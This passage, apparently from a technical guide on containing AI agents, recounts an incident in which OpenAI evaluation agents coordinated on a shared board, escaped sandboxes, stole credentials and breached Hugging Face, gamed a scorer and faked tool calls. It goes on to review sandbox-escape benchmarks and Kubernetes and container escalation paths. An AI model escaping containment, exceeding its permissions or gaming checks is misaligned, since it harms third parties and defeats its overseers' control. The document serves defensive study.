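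In this attempt, deployment was a means of passing a test, and the image contained a program to attack rather than another agent. OpenAI's report does not describe any agent starting a copy of itself on a machine it reached. Agents ran commands and a small remote-control program on Hugging Face's workers, while the models kept running at OpenAI.

### What METR and Redwood Research could see

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

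Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but those that found the board usually did. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% participated. METR reports that agents recognized the attack as outside their task but reasoned that it would help the group's research into cheating. They were also generally inclined to help their peers, which a test of one agent working alone would not have measured. In July, a single discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of other agents.

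OpenAI's investigation describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks, while METR's concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They held the flags back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so submitting the flags would have earned a perfect score. If METR is right, keeping answer keys off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

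OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators studied dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators could not run the research model or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact unpublished information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

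There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the intrusion. METR caught several errors in this work and expects others remain. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. The size of the message board is among the firmer findings. OpenAI used a simple text search to find the transcripts of agents that had used the board, and the investigators checked how complete the set was by trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to their writers. The account of the agents' motives depends more on AI-written summaries.

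### Which permissions allowed each step

The agents used permissions they already had or had stolen for some steps and exploited software flaws for others. The restrictions in the last column are based on the published accounts, and nobody has tested them by rerunning the incident.

| Step | What allowed it | Restriction that would have refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving messages for other agents | Many runs could write to one package service | A separate, read-only view of the service for each run |
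| Reaching the internet from a sandbox | The package service could contact outside addresses for a container | A short list of permitted destinations, enforced outside the service |
| Replacing a trusted image in OpenAI's cache | A flaw let an agent store its image under a trusted name | A signature check before any container starts from the image |
| Running code on Hugging Face's workers | Exposed user credentials could publish datasets, and workers ran code hidden in them | Processing that never executes code from an upload |
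| Taking control of a Hugging Face node | A worker could request other identities' tokens and contact the kubelet | A worker account with neither permission |
| Listing the contents of a connected cluster | A worker's service account could read the access tool's credential | No permission to read that secret |
| Starting a privileged container at Hugging Face | The agent's access let it create pods, and the cluster accepted a privileged one | An admission policy that rejects privileged containers |
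| Triggering Hugging Face's pipeline | A stolen key could edit the repository, and the pipeline ran on drafts | A person's approval before the pipeline runs a draft |
| Starting a privileged container at OpenAI | A compromised identity could create tokens for more powerful accounts | An identity without permission to create tokens |
| Creating public load balancers at OpenAI | Stolen cloud credentials could change the network | A cloud-wide ban on public load balancers |

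Podala Narasimha's list of permissions to deny agents includes reading secrets and requesting service account tokens, and both were important in the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the workers there were ordinary data-processing programs on which no one at Hugging Face had deployed an agent. The intruding agents gained whatever permissions those programs had.

Existing permissions blocked some requests. A GPT-5.6 agent on another Hugging Face worker obtained the node's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that node and its pod. Kubernetes denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents still read one secret containing 136 keys, so the number of denials is a poor measure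 of how well the controls worked.

Blocking the agents inside OpenAI sometimes only delayed them. After the rebuild in early July, agents tried and failed to become administrators of Artifactory on 9 July, but they found another flaw and succeeded on 13 July. On 19 July, one pod failed to attach a copy of a node's disk, but a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards. A blocked attempt helps responders only if it alerts them and they stop the agent before it finds another route.

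### A badly configured sandbox or a badly behaved model

On one reading, the incident was mainly a configuration failure. OpenAI told its agents to attack software, removed safeguards, gave many of them impossible tasks and connected them to a shared service that could reach the internet. The security company Rapid7 argues that the test environment, including workload identities, credential scope and network segmentation, should match the capability of the system being tested. The table supports much of this reading, since familiar controls could have blocked most of the steps.

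*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Other staff had noticed the message board weeks before, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance.

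OpenAI first treated the intrusion primarily as a security issue. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI now also calls it a failure of alignment, because the models resorted to forbidden strategies on hard tasks. The agents had been told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. In training, some agents had earned rewards for getting around such limits. For example, one had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so. It found that its browser ran with administrator rights and used them to change the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

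Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, about 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents might have stopped working on them if they could have reported failure without penalty. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which is useful in ordinary work.

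Configuration alone also can't explain the steps that exploited unknown flaws. Willison (2026) points to release notes for Artifactory that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Even if an administrator had followed every known recommendation in June, agents could still have taken over the package service. Tighter permissions around it would have limited what the agents gained, since permissions largely determined how far they got. The alignment failure helps explain why they kept looking for a way out.

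OpenAI stresses that its products have safeguards these evaluations lacked. In preliminary tests after the incident, it found that a production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs, so the result is hard to apply elsewhere. If one agent in ten attacked infrastructure without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, or 20 among 20,000 agents, and any of those 20 could share what it found with the rest.

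The production safeguards also cannot replace containment in this kind of test. OpenAI deliberately removes some of them to measure what its models can do, so the sandbox has to contain a less restrained model.

### Changes to OpenAI's research infrastructure

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required every workload in its research container service to run in a microVM, initially with no outbound network access. It also removed Artifactory from the service and prevented anyone from creating public load balancers. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. A microVM alone would not have been enough, since two agents had taken control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July.

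OpenAI's longer-term design therefore allows for the failure of any one layer. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, with independent network limits at the sandbox and around the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI described the work on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had also reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Many workloads remained paused until their environments met the new standard.

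OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But responders had already received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

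OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published a month later, describes an offline environment for training and testing, and reports that OpenAI used its strongest models to attack it. Their findings concerned escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. The same kinds of failure occurred in July, which is a good reason to keep testing the new environment.

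OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access and warns against relying on sandboxing alone. 日本時事新聞's news article on the announcement, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order research workloads to stop, which ends the models' output within 35 seconds of the order. On 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the runs until about five and a half hours after the first alert.

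## Separating the agent from the container engine

A coding agent often has good reason to start containers, and the quickest way to let it is to connect it to the host machine's container engine. This usually gives the agent control of the whole machine. There are several ways to let an agent build and run containers without that engine, but in all of them the agent still shares something with the host or with other users.

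### What the engine's interface accepts

A program starts a container by sending the engine a request that names an image and a command to run. The same request can ask the engine to share directories from the host, connect the container to the host's network, give it access to disks and other devices, or switch off parts of its isolation. Docker's engine normally runs as root, the Linux account that can read and change everything on the machine, so it can do all this even for a caller with an ordinary account. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the engine, because a caller can share the host's entire file system with a new container, which can then change any file in it.

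Much like Hardy's compiler, the engine checks whether the caller may use its interface, but not whether the caller could have opened the files it asks for itself. Programs normally connect to Docker's engine through a socket, a special file whose permissions determine who can connect. By default, anyone who can connect can make any request. Making the socket read-only inside the agent's container protects the file from being changed but still lets requests through. An administrator can also open the interface to the network. Docker cautions that containers may then be able to reach it even if a firewall keeps other machines out.

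*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2024. During a hacking test, its o1 model found a container engine interface exposed by mistake and used it to start containers and read protected files.

### Why coding agents want an engine

An agent correcting the online shop's delivery charges may need to build the image to check that the new version still packages correctly, start a database for its tests, or reproduce a bug that appears only with an old version of a library. Human developers use an engine on their laptops for all of this. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* argues that agents need one too. Docker has a product to sell, but some projects do have tests that start containers themselves and cannot run without an engine.

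Many tasks don't need a container engine. An agent that edits a function and runs its unit tests can use the programming language's own tools. If the tests use a database, the service that prepares the sandbox can start one beforehand and give the agent its address and a password. The agent can then use the database without choosing its image, mounts or privileges. This works only if someone knows in advance what the task will require.

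Running a second engine inside the agent's own container usually means making that container privileged. Passing the host's socket into the container avoids this but again gives the agent access to the host's engine. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a blog post by a developer in the company's expert programme, gives this dilemma as the reason Docker chose virtual machines for its agent sandboxes.

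### An engine without administrator rights

Docker's *Rootless mode* describes how to run the engine and its containers under an ordinary account. This relies on a user namespace, a kernel feature that lets a program act as root inside a container while having only ordinary rights outside it. Another Docker option also runs containers in a user namespace but leaves the engine running as root, so it does much less to contain an agent that controls the engine.

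With a rootless engine, an agent can still build images and run databases. If it mounts the host's file system in a container, the container gets only the access that the engine's account has. On a developer's laptop, that may still include her source code, cloud credentials and server login keys, which are often worth more to an attacker than the laptop. The engine therefore needs a separate account with nothing valuable in it. The agent can also stop or replace any container that the same engine runs, so two agents shouldn't share an engine.

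Containers in rootless mode still share the host's kernel, and a flaw in it could give the agent the administrator rights that the engine lacks. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because these namespaces expose more of the kernel to ordinary programs. Docker lists features that don't work in rootless mode, including AppArmor, which limits the files and system functions a program may use. Rootless mode is a considerable improvement when the main risk is the agent's own mistakes, but I would not rely on it alone when an attacker may control the agent.

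### A builder with no permanent service

Some tools can build an image without an engine. Buildah, an open-source example, runs as an ordinary process that builds the image and exits. It leaves no service running that the agent could send other requests to, and the build has only the rights of the account that started it. This suits an agent that only needs to build images, but an agent that needs a database running during its tests will also need a way to run it.

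Build instructions can include any command, so an agent with permission to build can also run code. That code runs on the host's kernel and can read whatever the builder can, which may include a credential for publishing to the registry. It is safer to build without that credential and leave publishing to the release pipeline. If the builder runs inside the agent's container, an administrator may have to relax some of the container's isolation so that the builder can set up its own file system. Relaxing too much of it recreates the privileged container that the builder was meant to replace.

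### A remote build service

An agent can instead send its source code to a service that builds the image on other machines and returns the image, the logs or the test results, so the agent's host needs no engine. The protection depends on how much control the service gives the agent. A service that passes the agent's choice of mounts and privileges straight to its engine is no safer than giving the agent direct access to that engine. Docker gives a similar warning about web servers that create containers for their users, since a malicious user may submit settings that the server fails to check.

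Even a service with a narrow interface runs the agent's code on a build machine, with that machine's identity and network access. The agent in the four-identity example started its route to the cluster administrator from a build runner. Build services also often cache earlier work. If an agent can write to a cache that other builds read, it can change what those builds produce, much as an OpenAI agent tried to do in July with its substituted image. An operator can reduce both risks by using a fresh machine for each build, keeping deployment credentials off it, and letting only trusted builds write to the shared cache.

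### A microVM with its own engine

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, gives each agent a microVM with its own kernel and container engine. The agent can be root there, install packages, build images and start as many containers as the microVM has room for. It can even have the engine share its host's whole file system, because that host is the microVM. Deleting the sandbox also deletes its images and containers. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the separate kernel and engine among five protections, along with controls on the network, the workspace and credentials.

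The sandbox normally shares the workspace, the directory of project files the agent is working on, with the developer's machine. Some of those files run automatically during ordinary work, such as build scripts and the hooks that Git, the version-control program, runs when someone saves a change. An agent could alter a hook inside the sandbox, and the developer would later run it on her own machine with her own permissions. Git's usual list of changes doesn't show hooks. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* includes its author's admission that he let an agent rewrite hundreds of files on his blog without ever opening the directory where hooks are stored. It recommends treating an agent's files like a contribution from a stranger.

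According to Docker's *Architecture*, developers have been able to create a sandbox with no shared workspace since version 0.42.0. They then have to move the finished work out another way, but they can inspect it before anything on the host runs it. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, which describes a trial and not a settled standard, notes that developers can share additional directories as read-only. This lets an agent consult a library without changing it.

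A virtual machine also makes the agent harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes complaints from security teams about Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant that runs code in a virtual machine. Their monitoring software could detect that the machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

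### Which kernel handles the agent's system calls

When a program opens a file or sends data over a network, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles these calls directly. Docker removes many of root's usual powers inside a container, but root's system calls still reach the kernel that the container shares with the host.

gVisor puts another kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, making a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel when it needs something. An attacker generally has to take over gVisor first and then find a way past the limits on gVisor itself. This is a stronger boundary, but gVisor is also software with flaws of its own. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier research that found vulnerabilities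 in its network code. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs on the company's servers.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles the agent's system calls. An agent that takes over this kernel controls everything inside the virtual machine but still has to escape it. Firecracker creates small virtual machines and supplies their virtual devices, such as disks and network cards. Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, which Firecracker can create, and lets tools such as Kubernetes manage the containers like ordinary ones. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for agent sandboxes, uses Firecracker because it has few virtual devices to attack and starts quickly enough to give every job its own machine.

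Firecracker still depends on the host's kernel because it uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. A flaw in KVM or in a virtual device can let an agent escape the virtual machine, even though the host never handles the agent's ordinary system calls.

### How often models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure how well models can break out of containers. Each test runs the agent in a container inside a virtual machine, and the agent succeeds if it retrieves a flag hidden in the virtual machine's files. The virtual machine prevents an agent that escapes the container from reaching real systems. The researchers tell the agent to escape but not which weakness they have left for it.

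Of the benchmark's 18 scenarios, four concern orchestration, for example a service account with too many permissions. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, including privileged containers and exposed engines. The other six involve the host's kernel, through either known flaws or weak separation between the container and the host. The researchers first tested three Claude 4.5 models, five OpenAI models and DeepSeek-R1. They planned five attempts per scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. They later tested four newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

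The table shows the two strongest models from the first group and all four from the second. It averages the paper's results within each layer, counting every scenario equally.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Orchestration | Runtime | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 73% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 75% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 30% | 90% | 57% |
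| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 25% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 30% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 65% | 93% | 87% |

Every model in the table succeeded every time in the orchestration scenario with the overly powerful service account, which needs no software flaw. The low orchestration scores therefore don't mean that clusters are safer than single machines. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro solved no other orchestration scenario, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved one more, in one attempt out of five. An exposed engine was similarly easy to exploit. Twelve of the 13 models escaped through it in all five attempts, and the smallest, GPT-5-nano, did so in three.

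Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 sandbox-escape scenarios at least once and succeeded in 84% of its attempts. AISI's March summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios, but that result is now out of date. None of the first nine models solved three of the kernel scenarios, while Mythos Preview later solved one of them in all five attempts and the other two in three of five. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model tried to exploit it. The researchers counted these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent.

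Some of the improvement probably comes from the newer models' token budget, which was 40 times larger, since success in the first tests rose with the number of tokens used. Scores also depend on a model's willingness to keep trying. GPT-5.2 scored well below GPT-5 overall, but it gave up early in 92% of its failed attempts, so its score may understate what it could do. With only five attempts per scenario, small differences between models mean little.

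Each scenario in the benchmark contains a known weakness, and nobody watches the agent or tries to stop it, so an 87% score doesn't mean that a model would escape from 87% of well-maintained containers. But developers can easily leave weaknesses by accident. While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models had escaped by four unintended routes, two of which used default login details for the virtual machine. In July, OpenAI's agents also used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine as a minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

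### Escapes from virtual machines

The benchmark excludes escapes from virtual machines, but the security company Trail of Bits has tested whether a model can escape from one. Its *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an August test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. A researcher asked the model to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. The virtual machine ran on QEMU, a widely used program that supports many virtual devices.

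He counts three escapes, though the first only crashed the host. After he updated the host's kernel, the agent escaped through flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had already fixed these flaws, but his Linux distribution had not. He then rebuilt QEMU and the library from the latest source code with only the features he needed. The agent escaped again by combining three previously unknown flaws with one whose fix had not reached his distribution's kernel. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a time with little help beyond restarting the machine when it crashed.

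The agent did not escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the host there too. The researcher suspects it might have succeeded with more time. His account covers a single computer and gives no success rates, so it can't establish how much safer Firecracker is. But it does show that "runs in a virtual machine" is too vague a description of a sandbox, because the number of virtual devices matters, as does how quickly the operator installs fixes for the host's kernel.

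### Access that someone gave the agent on purpose

Suppose a developer puts an agent in a Firecracker virtual machine and then connects the agent to the host's container engine so it can reuse images stored there. The agent can then take control of the host through the engine, without attacking Firecracker. A virtual machine doesn't prevent careless sharing either. Docker points out that an administrator can share the host's entire file system with a virtual machine, just as with a container.

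The same is true of credentials and permitted network routes. Anthropic reports that Claude Cowork's virtual machine worked as designed when an outside researcher showed how to get data out of it. A file with hidden instructions led Claude to upload other files from the workspace to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. Anthropic says that gVisor and its virtual machines have been dependable, and that a filter it built itself failed.

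Abdollahi and colleagues try to make such filters harder to bypass. In their design, a second virtual machine holds the agent's credentials and checks its network and file requests. Hardware protections separate this machine from the agent and the host. The checks should still work if the agent takes over its own kernel, but the researchers exclude misuse of remote services the agent has permission to use. A permitted request to a Kubernetes API server would still go through, so the cluster's own rules have to limit what the agent can change.

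## Limiting what an agent can do in a Kubernetes cluster

An agent that can reach a Kubernetes API server with a valid token can request any change, but the request must pass a series of checks before the change happens. The API server makes most of these checks before it stores anything, and later components mainly carry out what the server has accepted. If the server doesn't enforce a limit on an agent, those components probably won't either.

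### From a request to a running container

Suppose an operations agent at the online shop asks the API server to create a deployment in a namespace called shop. A deployment is a stored description of identical pods and how many of them Kubernetes should keep running.

The server first identifies the caller from its token, which here belongs to a service account in a separate namespace, `agents`. The server can't detect that a valid token has been stolen. It usually treats a request without a token as coming from an anonymous user, who has almost no permissions.

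The server then looks for a role that lets this account create deployments in the shop namespace, and it refuses the request if there is none. This check ignores most of the request's content, so a deployment that runs the shop's website needs the same permission as one that runs a second copy of the agent.

Admission policies check the content of a request and can reject one that specifies an unapproved image or a privileged container. The API server enforces namespace quotas at the same stage. These checks apply to requests that change something or open a connection into a container, but not to requests that only read, so an admission policy can't stop an agent from reading a secret that its role lets it read.

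Once the server has stored the deployment, controllers use their own identities to create its pods. A policy that bans privileged pods only when the agent requests them would therefore miss these pods. Limits on pods should apply to every pod in a namespace, whoever requests it.

The scheduler then chooses a node, or leaves the pod waiting if none is suitable. A pod's description can name a node directly and skip the scheduler, so scheduling is not a security check. The kubelet on the node can refuse to start a container, for example if the description forbids running as root and the image would run as root. But the kubelet has no record of whether a person, a pipeline or an agent requested the pod, so it can't apply a rule about agents.

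### What each permission is worth

Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC). Each rule in a role lists allowed actions, such as reading or deleting, and the types of resource they apply to, such as pods or secrets. The role applies either in one namespace or across the whole cluster. If a role lets an agent read pods and their logs in the shop namespace, the API server will refuse the same request in the payments namespace.

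Roles can only add permissions, so an administrator can't grant access to everything and then exclude secrets, and a second role never narrows the first. A role that covers all resource types also covers any type added to the cluster later. Podala Narasimha recommends giving agents read-only roles by default and never giving them a role that can make changes across the whole cluster.

Kubernetes permissions can cover part of a resource. For example, Kubernetes treats the number of copies in a deployment as a separate resource, called scale, so a role can let an agent change that number without letting it edit the rest of the deployment.

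Some permissions allow much more than their names suggest. An agent that can create workloads can use the secrets and service accounts in the namespace. Permission to update a deployment is nearly as powerful, because the agent can change the image or service account of a running program. An administrator who means only to allow routine maintenance could easily grant this permission.

An agent with permission to list secrets can read their contents as well as their names. Any of these secrets may be a credential for a system outside the namespace, like the credential an agent read at Hugging Face in July.

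An agent that can issue tokens can obtain one for another service account without starting a pod or reading a secret. Requests it makes with that token appear in the log under the other account's name. Taking away the agent's own permissions does not cancel a token it has already obtained.

Developers often have permission to run commands in existing containers because they need it for debugging. These commands can use the container's files, network access and, if there is one, service account token. An agent with this permission can act as any program in the namespace if the program's container lets the agent run commands.

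The API server somewhat reduces the risk of letting an agent edit roles, because it normally blocks an account from granting permissions it doesn't have. Two special actions, "escalate" and "bind", lift this restriction. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide for the company's managed Kubernetes service, names both as escalation risks. Even without them, an agent that can edit roles and their assignments can grant its own permissions to another agent.

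The guide also warns about permission to create persistent volumes or certificate signing requests. A persistent volume is a record of storage that pods can use, and it can point to a directory on a node. A certificate signing request is a request to the cluster for a new credential. An agent that can also approve these requests may be able to get a credential in another user's name. An administrator who finds any of these permissions in an agent's role should repeat the reach calculation.

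### Cutting a sandbox off from the control plane

Podala Narasimha proposes running generated code in a sandbox that has no service account token and no network route to the API server. The sandbox runs in a namespace that has no roles and rejects privileged containers. Each measure has gaps that the others help to cover.

Turning off automatic tokens works only if nobody turns them back on. A pod's own setting overrides the one on its service account, and a pod's description can also request a token explicitly. The program that creates the sandbox must therefore be trustworthy, and the agent should not be able to influence the pod's description.

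The sandbox's service account should have no role, so that a token is useless if it gets into the sandbox. An administrator should also check the roles given to groups, because Kubernetes puts all service accounts in a common group, and a role that someone gave to that group for convenience would also apply to the sandbox.

If a sandbox can't reach the API server over the network, an agent inside it can't use even a token stolen from elsewhere. The API server has an address inside the cluster and often a public one as well, and the network rules have to block both. Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project for agent workspaces, warns that a cluster without a network policy engine silently ignores these rules. An administrator would see the correct rules stored in the cluster while the sandbox could still reach everything. The simplest way to check that the rules are enforced is to try to connect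 to the blocked addresses from inside a sandbox.

An administrator can ban privileged containers from a namespace by labeling it with the "restricted" Pod Security Standard, a set of rules built into Kubernetes. The API server then rejects privileged pods there, along with pods that share the node's network or mount its directories. Anyone who can edit the namespace's labels can switch the rules off, so the agent must not have that permission.

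Podala Narasimha adds a monitor that kills any process in the sandbox that tries to open a token file. The sandbox should contain no token, so an attempt to read one is a strong sign of trouble. But the monitor works through the node's kernel and may miss files that a program opens inside a virtual machine with its own kernel. Operators who use the monitor with such a virtual machine should test whether it still works.

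An operations agent in the same design changes the cluster only through the tool servers, which run in a separate namespace under their own service accounts. A gateway checks each request and its arguments before a tool server acts on it, and the API server's own checks serve as a backup.

### A worked admission policy

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes an example of such a second check, an admission policy that runs inside the API server to enforce distinctions that roles can't make. A role can allow or forbid an agent to change the number of copies of a website, but it can't allow five copies and forbid zero.

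The policy covers requests to create, update or delete deployments and stateful sets, which are similar descriptions for programs such as databases that need a stable name and storage. It also covers requests that change only the number of copies. It applies when the caller is a service account in the agents namespace, and it has three rules:

- The request may not target the agents namespace or any namespace whose name begins with "kube-", which Kubernetes reserves for its own components.
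- The request may not delete anything.
- If the request specifies a number of copies, the number must be greater than zero.

The API server rejects a request that breaks any of these rules and logs the rejection. It also rejects a request if it can't evaluate a rule, so a faulty policy is more likely to block legitimate work than to let a forbidden change through.

The table applies the policy to an agent whose deployment is in the agents namespace and whose role permits every request listed. The results follow from the wording of the rules, and an operator should confirm them on a test cluster.

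| Request | Result | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the website's deployment | Refused | No permission to delete the whole namespace, which the policy doesn't cover |
| Edit the website's deployment to run zero copies | Refused | Nothing for this request |
| Set the copies to zero through the scale resource | Uncertain | A rule that treats a missing number as zero |
| Change the agent's own deployment | Refused | A similar rule for agents that run as another type of workload |
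| Replace the image in the website's deployment | Allowed | A rule against changing the description of the pods |
| Create a bare pod, without a deployment | Policy does not apply | No permission to create pods |
| Create a job, which runs a pod until it finishes | Policy does not apply | No permission to create jobs |
| Delete the website's deployment as a user or account outside the agents namespace | Policy does not apply | Rules that cover every caller, and limits on borrowing identities |

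The uncertain result comes from the third rule, which accepts any request that doesn't specify the number of replicas. This is harmless when the request contains a full deployment, because the API server sets a missing number to 1. But software that sends a request to the scale resource may omit the number when it is zero, so a request for zero replicas could pass.

#### Changes to the image

The policy allows the agent to replace the website's image because none of its rules checks the description of the pods. The agent could replace the website with a program of its choice, or make the website run under a more powerful service account. It could also take the website down by choosing an image that does nothing, without setting the number of copies to zero.

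An administrator could add a rule that rejects any change to the description. This would also block the standard restart command, which adds a timestamp to the description, so the rule would need an exception for that field. If the agent only has to change the number of copies, giving it permission for the scale resource alone is simpler. Checking image signatures would also help, but the check would still accept an old version of the website with a known security flaw.

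#### Other types of workload

The policy doesn't cover bare pods and jobs because it lists only two types of workload. Adding them would help until someone installed a component that defined another type. Giving the agent's role no permission to create workloads is safer, because RBAC denies any action an administrator hasn't granted.

#### Borrowed identities

Kubernetes impersonation lets an account with the right permission send a request in another user's name. The API server checks the request against that user's permissions. Podala Narasimha recommends impersonation elsewhere in the paper so that an agent can't exceed the authority of the person it is working for. But the policy applies only when the caller's name belongs to the agents namespace. If the agent impersonates an employee who is allowed to delete the website, the API server skips all three rules and deletes it. The same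 happens if the agent obtains a token for a service account in another namespace.

The tool servers cause a similar problem. They send the agent's changes to the API server under their own identities, and their namespace isn't the one in the policy. Podala Narasimha says that such policies should cover the identities of tools as well as agents, so this looks like an oversight in the example, but it affects one of the paper's main arguments. In one of the paper's example attacks, an attacker plants a log line instructing the agent to scale the shop's checkout to zero. Podala Narasimha counts three independent barriers to this attack, the last of which is this policy. As printed, the policy would not apply to a request from the tool server, leaving only two barriers.

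A better approach is to attach the rules to the namespaces that need protection and apply them to every caller except the release pipeline and a few administrators. The rules would then still apply when the agent impersonated another caller, as long as it had no permission to impersonate the exempt callers.

The paper reports no measurements. It proposes future experiments that would switch off the layers above each control and check whether that control prevents the harm on its own. In the checkout example, switching off the gateway's check should show that the policy doesn't cover the tool server.

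### Environments from approved templates

An agent that gets its workspace through Agent Sandbox needs no general permission to create workloads. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced the project that November as a formal subproject of Kubernetes. An administrator writes a template that fixes the image, the runtime, the resource limits and the network rules. A user or program then creates a claim that names a pool of sandboxes made from that template, and a controller assigns one to the claim.

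Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* calls the template an "admin-owned blueprint" and the claim "user-facing". In Red Hat's own version, administrators likewise choose the isolation and developers only ask for a sandbox. Permission to create claims is narrow because, by default, a claim can't specify an image, a service account or a mount.

An agent with the right permission can also create a sandbox directly, without a template. The agent then supplies the full description of the pod, so this permission is about as powerful as permission to create pods. Permission to edit a template is similarly powerful. An organization that wants to limit its agents should therefore give them, at most, permission to create claims.

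An agent often doesn't need permission to create sandbox claims. In an example from Agent Sandbox, a program called a dispatcher watches a queue of work from Anthropic and creates a claim for each session, so only the dispatcher needs that permission. A worker in the sandbox runs the agent's tool calls and sends the results back to Anthropic. When the session goes idle, the worker exits and the controller deletes the sandbox. An attacker who takes over one sandbox should get no more than one session's data, provided they can't escape the sandbox.

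#### Current version and defaults

The project has changed quickly. In February 2026, Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* gave instructions for installing version 0.1.0. By late November, the installation examples in Agent Sandbox's *Overview* used version 1.0.2. The format of its records is still labeled beta, and an example sandbox that Podala Narasimha published in October uses the older alpha format. Anyone copying published examples should check them against the current release.

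According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, a sandbox created from a template gets no service account token unless the template specifies one. Only the project's router can connect to the sandbox. The sandbox can reach the public internet, but not internal addresses or the metadata server, a service on cloud machines that can provide credentials. Claims cannot add environment variables or storage.

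These defaults are sensible but leave some gaps. If the cluster's API server has a public address, a rule that allows traffic to the whole public internet also lets the sandbox reach the server. The sandbox would have no token to present, but an agent could try one it found elsewhere. The administrator can close this gap by giving the API server only a private address or by allowing only a short list of destinations. Sandboxes also have no expiry time by default, so they remain until someone deletes them.

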